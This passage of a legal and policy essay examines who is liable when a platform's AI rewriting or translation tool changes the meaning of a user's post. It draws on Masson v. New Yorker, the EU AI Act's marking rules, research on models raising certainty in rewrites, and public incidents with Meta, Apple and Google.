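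The case is harder if the Spanish original was already defamatory and the translation made it worse. The patient would be liable for the harm among Spanish readers, and perhaps for the harm an accurate translation would have done among English readers. The platform should be liable for the rest, but the clinic might struggle to prove which customers it lost to which version.

### Sharing the loss

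When two people are liable for the same harm, English law generally lets the claimant recover the full amount from either. Whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court sets a share that is just and equitable in view of each person's responsibility for the damage. The share can range from nothing to the full amount.

Suppose the patient clicked through without reading, both the patient and the platform are liable, and a court awards the clinic £10,000. The clinic will probably collect it all from the platform, which has the money. If the court considers the patient 40% responsible, the platform can claim £4,000 from the patient, but it bears that loss too if the patient cannot pay. Some American states instead make each wrongdoer liable only for their own share, at least for some kinds of loss. There, the clinic would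 lose the £4,000 if the patient could not pay.

A person can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the claimant, here the clinic. If the platform has a safe harbour, or the English defence for website operators, the patient may have to pay the whole £10,000 and recover nothing from the platform, even if the judge thinks the model was mostly to blame. The patient therefore has a reason to support the clinic's argument that the platform was more than a host.

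Section 230 could have the same effect in the United States, because it would probably block a contribution claim that treated the platform as the publisher of the patient's words. If a court decided that the patient and the platform were both responsible "in part" for developing version C, the platform would lose that protection and the ordinary state rules on sharing the loss would apply.

A patient who cannot claim contribution could still try to sue the platform for breach of contract. LinkedIn makes this difficult by excluding liability for harm to reputation, including from defamatory statements, and for changes to a member's content. It also caps its liability to a member at the fees they paid or $1,000. These limits do not apply to gross negligence or to some careless breaches of important obligations, and European consumer law can override unfair terms. But a member with a free account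 would start from a weak position.

### Does a click transfer all responsibility?

Platforms have an interest in making users responsible for the AI-generated text they share. LinkedIn tells members that generated content may be inaccurate or misleading, asks them to review and edit it before sharing, and makes them responsible for ensuring that it follows the site's rules. A later version of the terms also makes users responsible for checking the accuracy of any output they plan to use, according to ConductAtlas.

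There is a good argument for this. Only the patient has the bank statements, so nobody at the platform can tell whether the clinic charged twice. If clicking to approve the text had no legal effect, people could also ask a model to strengthen an accusation, publish it, and then blame the software.

However, the terms are an agreement between only the platform and the patient, so they can affect how those two share the loss but cannot take away the clinic's claim against the platform. American judges have also been reluctant to treat the user's final decision as conclusive. Kozinski's comparison with the cinema projectionist and Seeborg's ruling on Meta's advertising tools both leave room for a platform to be responsible for text its user chose to publish.

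The patient knows how strong the evidence is, while the platform can find out how often its model deletes expressions of doubt and whether users notice. A click is good evidence that the patient accepted a sentence, but little evidence of whether the platform took reasonable care in suggesting it. If the platform knew that its "Concise" button often removed phrases like "I think", and that most people accepted the result within a second or two, it would be odd to ignore that knowledge when dividing the loss.

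A court could still order the patient to contribute 100% in some cases. That might be fair if the preview showed "I can't prove it" crossed out in red and the patient posted version C anyway, because the patient would have seen the deletion and chosen to accept it. A patient who pressed the same button after a preview that hid the deletion should pay a smaller share.

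## Change of meaning as a legal test

LinkedIn promises to take steps to avoid changing what a post means, and courts and legislators also use change of meaning as a test. Other laws are stricter and withdraw a platform's protection if it makes any modification. Which test applies determines whether a platform is safer correcting a typo such as "clinc" or leaving it alone.

### Rules against any modification

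The strict test comes from the safe harbours for companies that carry information without keeping it. Article 4 of the DSA protects a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, only if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. Article 5 has a similar condition for caches, the temporary copies that speed up delivery. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act also protects conduits and caches only if they do not modify the content, though it covers only copyright claims, not libel. Neither law applies this condition to hosts.

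India's Information Technology Act comes closer to doing so, because its section 79 covers hosts as well as networks. To be protected, an intermediary must exercise due diligence and meet one of two conditions. Either its function is limited to giving access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. A platform that automatically corrected posts would fail the second condition. It would then have to argue that its function was still limited to providing access, which is difficult if the software also edits.

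These rules suit transmission well. People who send an email want it delivered as they wrote it, and the network operator has no good reason to reword it. A conduit also gets unusually strong protection, which it can normally keep even after being told that the information is illegal, so it seems fair to expect it to stay passive. The condition is also easy to check, since a computer can compare the message sent with the message delivered without interpreting either. The DSA's preamble allows technical changes that leave the information intact, so a network can split a message into packets.

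Rewriting is different because users often want their words changed. Under the strict test, a platform would lose as much protection by correcting the misspelling "clinc" as by deleting "I can't prove it". It could respond by withdrawing its tools, including translation, which replaces every word. Or it could decide that, with its protection already lost, it had no legal reason to limit its model's changes.

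The strict test would also miss some of the worst cases. Version D adds a headline elsewhere, "Clinic overcharges patients", but leaves the patient's post unchanged, so the platform could truthfully say that it had not modified the post. A rewrite button changes the text before the patient submits it. If the patient accepts version C, "The clinic billed me twice", the platform then passes on that sentence unchanged.

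### Altered quotations in Masson v. New Yorker

The US Supreme Court rejected a strict test for altered words in 1991, in a libel case against the journalist Janet Malcolm. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him. Malcolm interviewed him at length for *The New Yorker*, which published her two-part article in December 1983. Long passages in quotation marks made him look vain and unscrupulous, and he sued.

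In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), six disputed quotations did not match anything in more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said she had taken notes of other conversations, which Masson denied. The case reached the Court before any trial, so the judges had to assume Masson was right except where the tapes showed otherwise.

Masson proposed a rule much like the one for conduits. Any knowing change to a quotation, beyond correcting its grammar or syntax, would prove a knowing falsehood. The Ninth Circuit had gone to the other extreme and protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Judge Kozinski, who later wrote the Roommates.com opinion, dissented in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* He objected that, under that test, a quotation could differ significantly from the speaker's words if the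 writer could defend it "with a straight face".

Justice Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected both rules. Journalists have to tidy up speech, and he saw no way to separate tidying from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader". But readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own, not the writer's interpretation, so a rational interpretation was not enough to justify an altered quotation. Under the standard he adopted, a deliberate alteration does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

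The Court then compared each quotation with the tapes.

| What Malcolm published | What the tapes contained | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Masson was "like an intellectual gigolo" | Senior analysts saw him as "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes. The published phrase suggests someone who trades integrity for gain |
| Freud's house would be a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; elsewhere, Masson talked of great parties at the house | Yes, though the Court found this closer |
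| He took the name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| He did not know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He said it because he believed it was true | Yes. The change could injure a scholar's reputation |
| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived" after Freud | He held a position no other analyst held, and "analysis stands or falls with me now" | Yes. The tapes had neither the substance nor the arrogant tone |
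| Asked to stay silent because it was honourable, he was "the wrong man" | He was also told that silence would save face and might get him reinstated | Yes |

The "wrong man" quotation is the closest to version C because Masson complained about what Malcolm had left out. The trial judge had treated the cut as an editorial judgment that courts should not question. The Supreme Court thought the cut could make a man who refused a bargain look like one who refused to behave honourably. Malcolm's omission was litigated, unlike the deleted "not" in Roommates.com, which Kozinski invented as an example.

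The size of a cut was a poor guide to whether it was material. Malcolm dropped most of Masson's long explanation of his name, including his grandfather's wish to hide that he was Jewish. The Court still thought she had conveyed the gist, that Masson had taken an abandoned family name as his middle name. That ruling is debatable, because returning to one's roots is a different reason for taking a name from liking how it sounds. The ruling is easier to defend if the test covers only changes that could damage someone's reputation.

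Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, would have let a jury consider all six quotations. In his view, knowingly attributing words to someone who never said them is a knowing falsehood, and the majority was allowing a reporter to "lie a little, but not too much". Writers who were unsure could leave out the quotation marks, and Malcolm had tapes to check. This objection has some force against platforms, because they have the user's exact draft when they change it and could label the result as edited.

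White also thought the majority's standard less manageable, and the two trials that followed give him some support. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1993), the first jury found all five remaining quotations false and defamatory. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* reports that the magazine was not liable and dropped out of the case. *Masson v. Malcolm et al* says that a second jury found only two quotations false and one defamatory, and none of them reckless, so Malcolm won. The juries may have heard different evidence and arguments, but a test under which one jury finds five quotations false and the next finds two is hard to plan around. Comparing a one-sentence draft with a one-sentence rewrite should at least be easier than comparing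 a magazine article with 40 hours of tape.

### What Masson means for a rewritten post

Masson was the person misquoted, so his counterpart is the patient, not the clinic. A post under the patient's name has much the same effect as quotation marks, because readers assume the patient chose the words. The Court treated what the manner of a statement conveys about the speaker as part of its meaning. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the quotation, it could have harmed Lennon whether or not the claim was true. Version C could similarly make the patient look like someone who accuses others without evidence, even if the clinic turned out to have billed twice.

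As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm knew a quotation was false or was reckless about whether it was. A private person such as the patient usually has to prove only negligence, which matters when no employee has read the rewrite.

The opinion also discusses a precedent that platforms could use. In Time v. Pape, a magazine summarised a government report about police brutality and left out the warning that the account came from a civil complaint. This omission closely resembles dropping "I can't prove it", and the magazine won. Kennedy explained that the magazine's writer had been interpreting an ambiguous source, and that nobody in that case had made up a quotation. Pape might therefore help a platform defend a summary in its own voice, such as "A patient says the clinic billed them twice". It would help much less with version C, because that version appears as the patient's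 own sentence and the patient's draft was clear about the lack of proof.

### Editing and marking under the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act uses change of meaning for a more limited purpose. It requires the provider of a system that generates or manipulates text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so a platform that builds a rewrite button on another company's model can be a provider. This marking duty is separate from the visible disclosure that Article 50(4) requires for some published text.

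A provider does not have to mark output if the system only assists with standard editing, or if it does not substantially alter the input or its semantics (what the input says). Another exception covers law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines on these exceptions. Point 90 describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for instance with small edits to grammar or readability, without generating anything new. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". Point 91 uses the same three words for substantial alteration and calls for case-by-case assessment. Point 92 exempts small changes even when the tool can also make large ones. A platform therefore need not mark a corrected "clinc" merely because the same model can also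 write essays.

The examples that follow sort most kinds of rewriting:

- Grammar correction, spellchecking and minor polishing are exempt if they do not change the text's "substance, meaning, style or messaging".
- Translations are exempt.
- Summaries need marking.
- Paraphrases and rewrites need marking if they change "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed its formal adoption, and so its application, until translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted, offers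 them in 23 languages and mentions no change to the July wording.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this period has now ended. A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

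### The four versions

The table assumes that the platform made each change automatically.

| Version | Did the platform modify the post? | Is there a material change of meaning? | Does the output need marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "clinc" corrected | Yes | No | No |
| B: politer, same claim | Yes | No | Unclear |
| C: "The clinic billed me twice" | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| D: "Clinic overcharges patients" | No, it added a headline | Yes, compared with the post | Probably |

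The strict test treats versions A, B and C alike but allows D, which is nearly the reverse of how much harm each could do. The Masson test and the definition of a meaning-preserving rewrite both separate A and B from C and D.

A platform could argue against marking version C on the ground that the guidelines exclude output that merely reproduces or arranges existing content, since all five words are the patient's. But the guidelines' examples are systems that select items without manipulating them, such as those that make playlists, whereas this model altered the item. The platform could also rely on the exclusion for short sequences of letters, such as single words, image captions and labels. Version C is short, but it is a complete accusation and doesn't label anything.

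That second argument works better for version D, because a headline does label a post. But "Clinic overcharges patients" also makes a claim that people will read and may act on, and according to the guidelines, the marking duty exists to protect people from deception. A title such as "Medical billing" would fit the exclusion for short labels much better.

### Exempt translations and marked style

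The guidelines attach a proviso about meaning to the exemption for stylistic polishing, but not to the one for "AI-generated translations of text". If the patient writes in Spanish and the platform's English translation leaves out the doubts, the translation has the same effect as version C, but the exemption appears to cover it. A regulator could reply that the examples illustrate minor alterations, and that under point 91 a translation that turns a suspicion into a fact is not minor.

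Exempting all translations is easier to defend as a practical rule. A provider has to build marking into its system before anyone uses it, and cannot mark only the mistranslations because it does not know which they are. Marking every translation would give readers the same warning about good and bad ones. But this argument is about what is worth marking, so it is no reason for a court to treat every translation as faithful.

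It is unclear whether a change of style alone can take an edit outside the exceptions. Under points 90 and 91 it could, because they cover a change that affects "meaning, style or intent". The example about paraphrasing instead refers to changes in "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three must change. The two readings may give different results for Version B, which makes the same claim about the clinic in a politer voice and opens with a sentence that the model wrote. A cautious company would probably mark it.

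One reason to count style is that marking is meant to let people distinguish AI-made text from human writing, and a post in a model's voice can mislead them about that even if every claim in it is the user's. The combined result, oddly, is that a Spanish speaker who lets the platform translate a complaint gets an unmarked post, while one who writes it in rough English and asks for a thorough polish may get a marked one, even though the polished post could easily be more faithful. Under Masson, manner also counts, but only when it conveys something that could damage the speaker's reputation. That limit suits liability better, because nobody is likely to suffer a loss if the patient sounds more polite.

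### Exemption from marking and liability

An exemption from marking does not protect a platform from liability. According to the European Commission, the marking duty concerns how content came about, not who created it, and a mark should not affect whether the content is judged illegal. An image that infringes copyright does not become lawful because it is marked. Likewise, a translation that falsely accuses the clinic can be defamatory even though the provider had no duty to mark it, and the platform may have no hosting exemption for it.

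A breach of the marking duty does not prove the clinic's case either. If the platform should have marked version C and did not, a regulator can fine the provider, but the clinic still has to show that the sentence was defamatory. A mark would also have done little for the clinic. Readers' software could detect from it that AI had altered the text, but not that the patient's doubts were missing, and versions B and C could carry identical marks.

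The clinic might argue that by marking version C the platform admitted changing its meaning. That would be weak evidence, since a company can mark everything its model produces to avoid a fine. A court could learn more from a company's decision not to mark a tool's output. If the company relied on the exception for unaltered semantics, the clinic could ask what testing it had done before concluding that its tool did not change the meaning.

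## How often models change meaning, and whether the change can be detected

A company that wants to test its rewriting tool first has to decide what counts as a change of meaning. People can agree that a rewrite keeps the gist and still disagree about whether dropping the word "may" matters, so narrow questions are easier to answer than whether two texts mean the same thing. The table applies six narrow questions to the patient's post, "I can't prove it, but I think the clinic may have billed me twice."

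| Part of the meaning | Question for the checker | A rewrite that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what | Does everyone have the same role? | "I may have billed the clinic twice" |
| Negation | Does the rewrite deny the same things? | "I can prove it" |
| Quantity | Are the numbers, amounts and frequencies the same? | "The clinic may have billed me many times" |
| Certainty | Does the author sound equally sure? | "The clinic billed me twice" |
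| Attribution | Does each claim still come from the same person? | "Staff think the clinic may have billed me twice" |
| Stance | Is the author still for or against the same thing? | "Billing at the clinic: my experience" |

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests testing a rewrite by looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. The patient's draft allows that the clinic may have billed only once, and version C rules this out. The checker doesn't need to know what the clinic did. The test also works in reverse, for a rewrite that weakens a firm claim. It works less well for stance, because an author can drop a criticism without ruling anything out.

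### Similarity, entailment and model judges

The automatic check that takes the least computing power compares the embeddings of the original text and the rewrite. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure treats the two lists as arrows a and b and takes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| |b|). The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

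Comparing embeddings is good at catching a rewrite that changes the subject, but bad at catching a lost "may" or "not". Many embedding models average over all the words in a sentence, and the patient's draft has fourteen. Changing "can't" to "can" leaves the other thirteen words and the topic unchanged, so the embedding may hardly change.

Researchers still check rewrites by requiring a minimum similarity to the original. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a dataset of hateful posts with cleaned-up versions, combines a minimum similarity of 0.70 with a yes-or-no question to a language model. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) sets the minimum at about 0.68, which nearly all the edits in a large collection of human revisions would meet. A rewrite that only removed the word "not" from a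 sentence would probably meet both minimums.

An entailment check tests whether a second text must be true if the first one is. The result is entailment if it must be, contradiction if the two texts conflict, and neutral if the first text doesn't determine whether the second is true. The result can depend on which text comes first. "The clinic billed me twice" entails "The clinic may have billed me twice," but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. A checker therefore has to test whether the draft entails the rewrite to find claims the model added or strengthened, and whether the rewrite entails the draft to find what the model dropped.

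Similarity and entailment can give very different results. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) reports tests of a tool that tones down emotional text. The tool's two settings had nearly the same average similarity, 0.846 for "Balanced" and 0.827 for "Cool", but the entailment rate was 95.1% for Balanced and only 27.8% for Cool. The paper treats Cool's low entailment rate as harmless, because Cool added supplementary text and under 4% of its rewrites contradicted the original.

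A low contradiction rate isn't very reassuring, though. Version C doesn't contradict the patient's draft, since a clinic that may have billed twice may in fact have done so. Version B would also be classed as neutral, because the draft doesn't imply its polite request for advice. To tell B from C, a checker has to split the rewrite into separate claims and test each one. Only version C makes a claim about the clinic that the draft doesn't support.

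A more flexible method is to show both texts to a language model and ask it to compare them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked GPT-5.4 mini to rate, on a five-point scale, which of two texts expressed the main finding with greater certainty. They did not tell the model which text was the original. They asked twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and counted a tie if the model picked a different text each time.

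The researchers then compared this judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The people agreed with each other only weakly, but the model's answers matched their average view better than a typical individual's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). The model also did better than an older classifier that scores each text separately. Such classifiers gave nearly everything a high score, which made it hard for them to distinguish moderate from strong certainty.

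### What models did to students' essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' edits with people's edits to the same texts. The texts were 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and told the models to revise generally, edit minimally, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

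The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, as measured by embeddings. The models' general revisions moved them much further, and all in roughly the same direction. The models used more positive words and more negative ones, and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Cutting pronouns could hurt a complaint like the patient's, because "I think" marks a claim as one person's opinion.

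A grammar edit can alter an argument by changing a few words. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready", followed by a condition about efficient implementation. The edit deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the first clause now counts against the second.

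The result for minimal edits is weaker than it sounds. Abdulhai and colleagues describe these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in their appendix was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," so a model that rewrote the whole essay was following the prompt. On one embedding measure, without the expert's comments, this prompt moved essays by 0.240 with GPT-5 mini and 0.347 with Gemini, while asking for grammar corrections moved them by only 0.051 and 0.039.

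With the expert's comments added, grammar edits shifted the essays about three times as far on another measure (from 0.013 to 0.042 with GPT-5 mini). Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so the models were probably trying to follow two conflicting instructions. Embeddings also respond to style, so a large shift doesn't show how many of an essay's claims changed. The study is good evidence that models edit more heavily than people do, and in a common direction, but it doesn't provide an error rate for a rewrite button.

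In another experiment by the same researchers, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly chosen to have access to a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

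Access to the chatbot was randomly assigned, but heavy use was not. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would explain some of the difference. The finding about satisfaction is a warning to platforms that judge a rewriting tool by whether users like it.

### How often certainty changes

Belem and colleagues come closer to measuring how often a model produces something like version C. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and counted how often the rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

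| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite it as newspaper reporting | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Llama 3.3, however, lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences.

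Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A post can also easily pass through several models, if its author polishes it with a phone's AI tool, the platform adjusts the tone and another tool summarises it for readers.

People also exaggerate when they report science. The same judge found that 23.9% of news versions written by people changed the level of certainty, about half the rate of the best model on that task. Belem and colleagues warn that the comparison was not controlled, because the human writers may have known more about the research and had other aims.

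Telling models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty helped only partly. The average rate of change fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the errors, so models understated claims about as often as they overstated them. Larger models weren't reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% to 55.7% between the smallest and largest Claude models tested, but rose slightly, from 44.3% to 46.1%, between the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models.

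These rates are for scientific and medical English, not for complaints on a social network. They also include slight changes, many of which would not be material under the Supreme Court's standard in Masson. The share of claims with changed certainty was lower in whole abstracts, at 15% to 24.8%, though that measurement is less thoroughly validated.

### Softer wording and the original claim

A tool that softens posts can remove a complaint along with the insult. *AraDetox* (2026), a study of offensive posts in several varieties of Arabic, had people rate whether models' rewrites removed the offence and whether they kept the meaning. The raters judged that between 86.25% and 92.57% of the rewrites kept the meaning, so roughly 7% to 14% did not.

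The raters recorded new content separately. GPT's rewrites added more than Gemini's but kept the original meaning about as often. That is a good result if the aim is a polite version of the same message, but less good for users, whose names would appear on sentences they never wrote.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, used 57 measures to examine how models improve arguments. The models shortened the texts and merged sentences, and the rewritten texts scored higher on persuasion and coherence. After such a rewrite, a patient who wanted to raise a doubt could end up making a more persuasive accusation.

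Ziegenbein and colleagues found that models tend to make scattered, interdependent edits and often change a text's meaning, while human editors usually make self-contained edits that preserve it. The researchers trained a model to suggest edits more like a person's, which the writer can accept or reject one by one. Several rounds of these edits made arguments nearly as appropriate as complete rewriting did, which suggests that a platform may be able to keep more of what the writer wrote without losing much civility.

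### A planted error in a reworded passage

A platform might hope that a second model will notice when the first changes a patient's meaning. Kaliutau tested this in November 2026 with passages on 80 topics, planting one change in each. Forty of the changes affected possibility or necessity, such as "may" becoming "will". Another 29 affected a frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent".

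Four models judged whether each altered passage kept the meaning of the original. They judged it once with only the planted change, and once after Gemma 4 31B had reworded the surrounding sentences and left the altered one untouched. They then judged the reworded passages again using a short checklist that covered things like negation, frequency and certainty, with instructions to reject any change. Every planted change altered the meaning, so every approval in the table is a mistake.

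| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau compared results on the topics for which a judge gave a usable answer in both conditions. Rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 (GLM) to 60.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points. The checklist then reduced them by 24.0 (GLM) to 76.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points.

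Some judges detected the change and approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek first rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always". After the rewording, it approved the passage and mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the passage again. DeepSeek seems to have been able to detect the difference but to have applied too loose a standard for "preserves the meaning".

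Most rewriting tools change several things at once, so the reworded passages are closer to what a platform would have to check. But the experiment used one rewriter and planted changes chosen by one person. In 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau had reviewed, something besides the planted change had apparently changed too, so a judge with the checklist may sometimes have rejected a passage for that reason instead. Because Kaliutau planted the errors, the results don't measure how often a model would make them itself.

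Nobody tested how often the checklist rejects a faithful paraphrase, which is the larger gap. The only harmless change in the experiment was an added heading, and GLM with the checklist accepted only 69 of 77. If a tool makes 1,000 rewrites and 100 of them change the meaning, a checker that catches 90% of the bad rewrites and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will raise 180 alarms, half of them false. The platform could show the author the original each time, which is fairly easy, but authors who see too many needless warnings may stop reading them.

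### Errors that reached the public

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. According to Orie, in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*, Meta's automatic translation on Instagram began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". People reading in English saw this under his name, and his office pointed out that many might not realise they were reading a translation.

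According to The Week's *Faulty auto-translation of Kannada on Meta platforms distorting facts CM Siddaramaiah* (2025), his media adviser emailed Meta on 16 July and asked it to suspend Kannada translation until it was more accurate. Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed the problem. But when the BBC checked a day later, the English text correctly described the actress as the person "who passed away yesterday" but wrongly said she was the one paying "his last respects" (BBC, *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*).

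In December 2024 Apple's software summarised a BBC news alert as saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, which he had not done. Willison (2024) noted that the same feature had reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison believed that readers' phones generated these summaries. If so, a publisher would have no copy to check and would rely on readers to report mistakes.

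The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. They returned with iOS 26 later in 2025, labelled and in italics, and users could choose which kinds of app to include (MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) described the test version). The setup screen warned that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Apple was honest about the risk but left readers to check the summaries themselves.

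Journalists found more errors in the AI headlines in Google's Discover feed, both on their own articles and on those of other outlets. Ars Technica told readers in a headline not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to "be priced like" a console. Google changed this to "Steam Machine price revealed", according to The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, although the article revealed no price. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google put "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

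Google did not withdraw the feature. In January 2026 it said the headlines covered a topic across several sites and were not rewrites of any one article's headline, and that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* objects that the notice about AI is hidden under a "See more" button, so readers will take the headline for the publisher's own. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy here, because readers who never see the original headline have no reason to be dissatisfied with the new one. By June Google had begun replacing some publishers' links with AI-written summaries of related stories (Tobitt, 2026, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*).

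In each of these cases, someone outside the company reported the error, usually a newsroom or a politician's staff. The patient has no newsroom or staff to do that. Most errors in ordinary users' posts would never make the news, so public incidents are a poor guide to how often those posts change meaning.

Testing each claim against its source might have caught many of these errors before publication. A warrant does not imply an arrest, and a warning about a price does not imply that anyone has revealed it. A change Google made in its search results is harder to catch. Gruber (2026) quotes Sean Hollister of The Verge on a headline on that site, which said that an AI tool for cheating on everything "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which Hollister thought sounded almost like an endorsement. The new headline makes no claim,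 so an entailment check has nothing to test. It would fail Kaliutau's checklist because it drops a claim, but so would almost any short title.

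## Which division of duties would reward tools that keep the meaning

Companies can catch many changes of meaning before anyone else reads them, but testing costs money. Whether they pay for it depends a good deal on who bears the losses from the errors they miss. The law could leave those losses with the people harmed, shift them to the platform or the user, or protect platforms only if they take certain precautions.

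### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a tool makes 1,000,000 rewrites that are together worth $10,000 to users. The provider takes $2,500 of that through fees or advertising, and users keep the other $7,500. In 5,000 of the rewrites (0.5%), the tool changes the meaning and harms somebody, by $1 on average. A check costing $2,000 would reduce these errors to 1,000 (0.1%). It would prevent $4,000 of harm, so it is worth running.

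The table shows what a provider that cared only about profit would do. Net social value is the $10,000 minus the cost of the check and the remaining harm. Damages do not change this total because they only move money between parties.

| Rule | What the provider does | Provider's profit | Remaining harm | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Runs the tool without the check | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
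| Strict liability | Withdraws the tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence | Runs the tool with the check | $500 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Liability on the user alone | Runs the tool without the check | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Protection conditional on the check | Runs the tool with the check | $500 | $1,000 | $7,000 |

A provider with full immunity has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on a check that protects other people. Under negligence, a court would probably say that the provider should have spent $2,000 to prevent $4,000 of harm. It could owe up to $5,000 if it skipped the check, so it runs the check and keeps $500. But because it has then taken reasonable care, a clinic harmed by one of the remaining 1,000 errors gets nothing.

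Under strict liability, the provider would pay for the check and also owe $1,000 for those last errors. Because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit, it would lose $500 and so would withdraw a tool that could have produced $7,000 of value.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, give a similar example about hosting. In it, a piece of content is worth 15 to users and 30 to the platform, but causes 40 of harm to others. Society gains 5 from the content, but a platform that had to pay the full 40 would remove it. They suggest that damages should ideally equal the harm minus the users' benefit, here 25, so that the platform keeps the content.

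That formula is meant for deciding whether to host something at all, and it works badly for deciding how carefully to run a tool. Users gain $7,500 from the rewriting tool, more than the $5,000 of harm it does without the check, so damages would fall to zero and the provider would again have no reason to run the check.

### If only the user is liable

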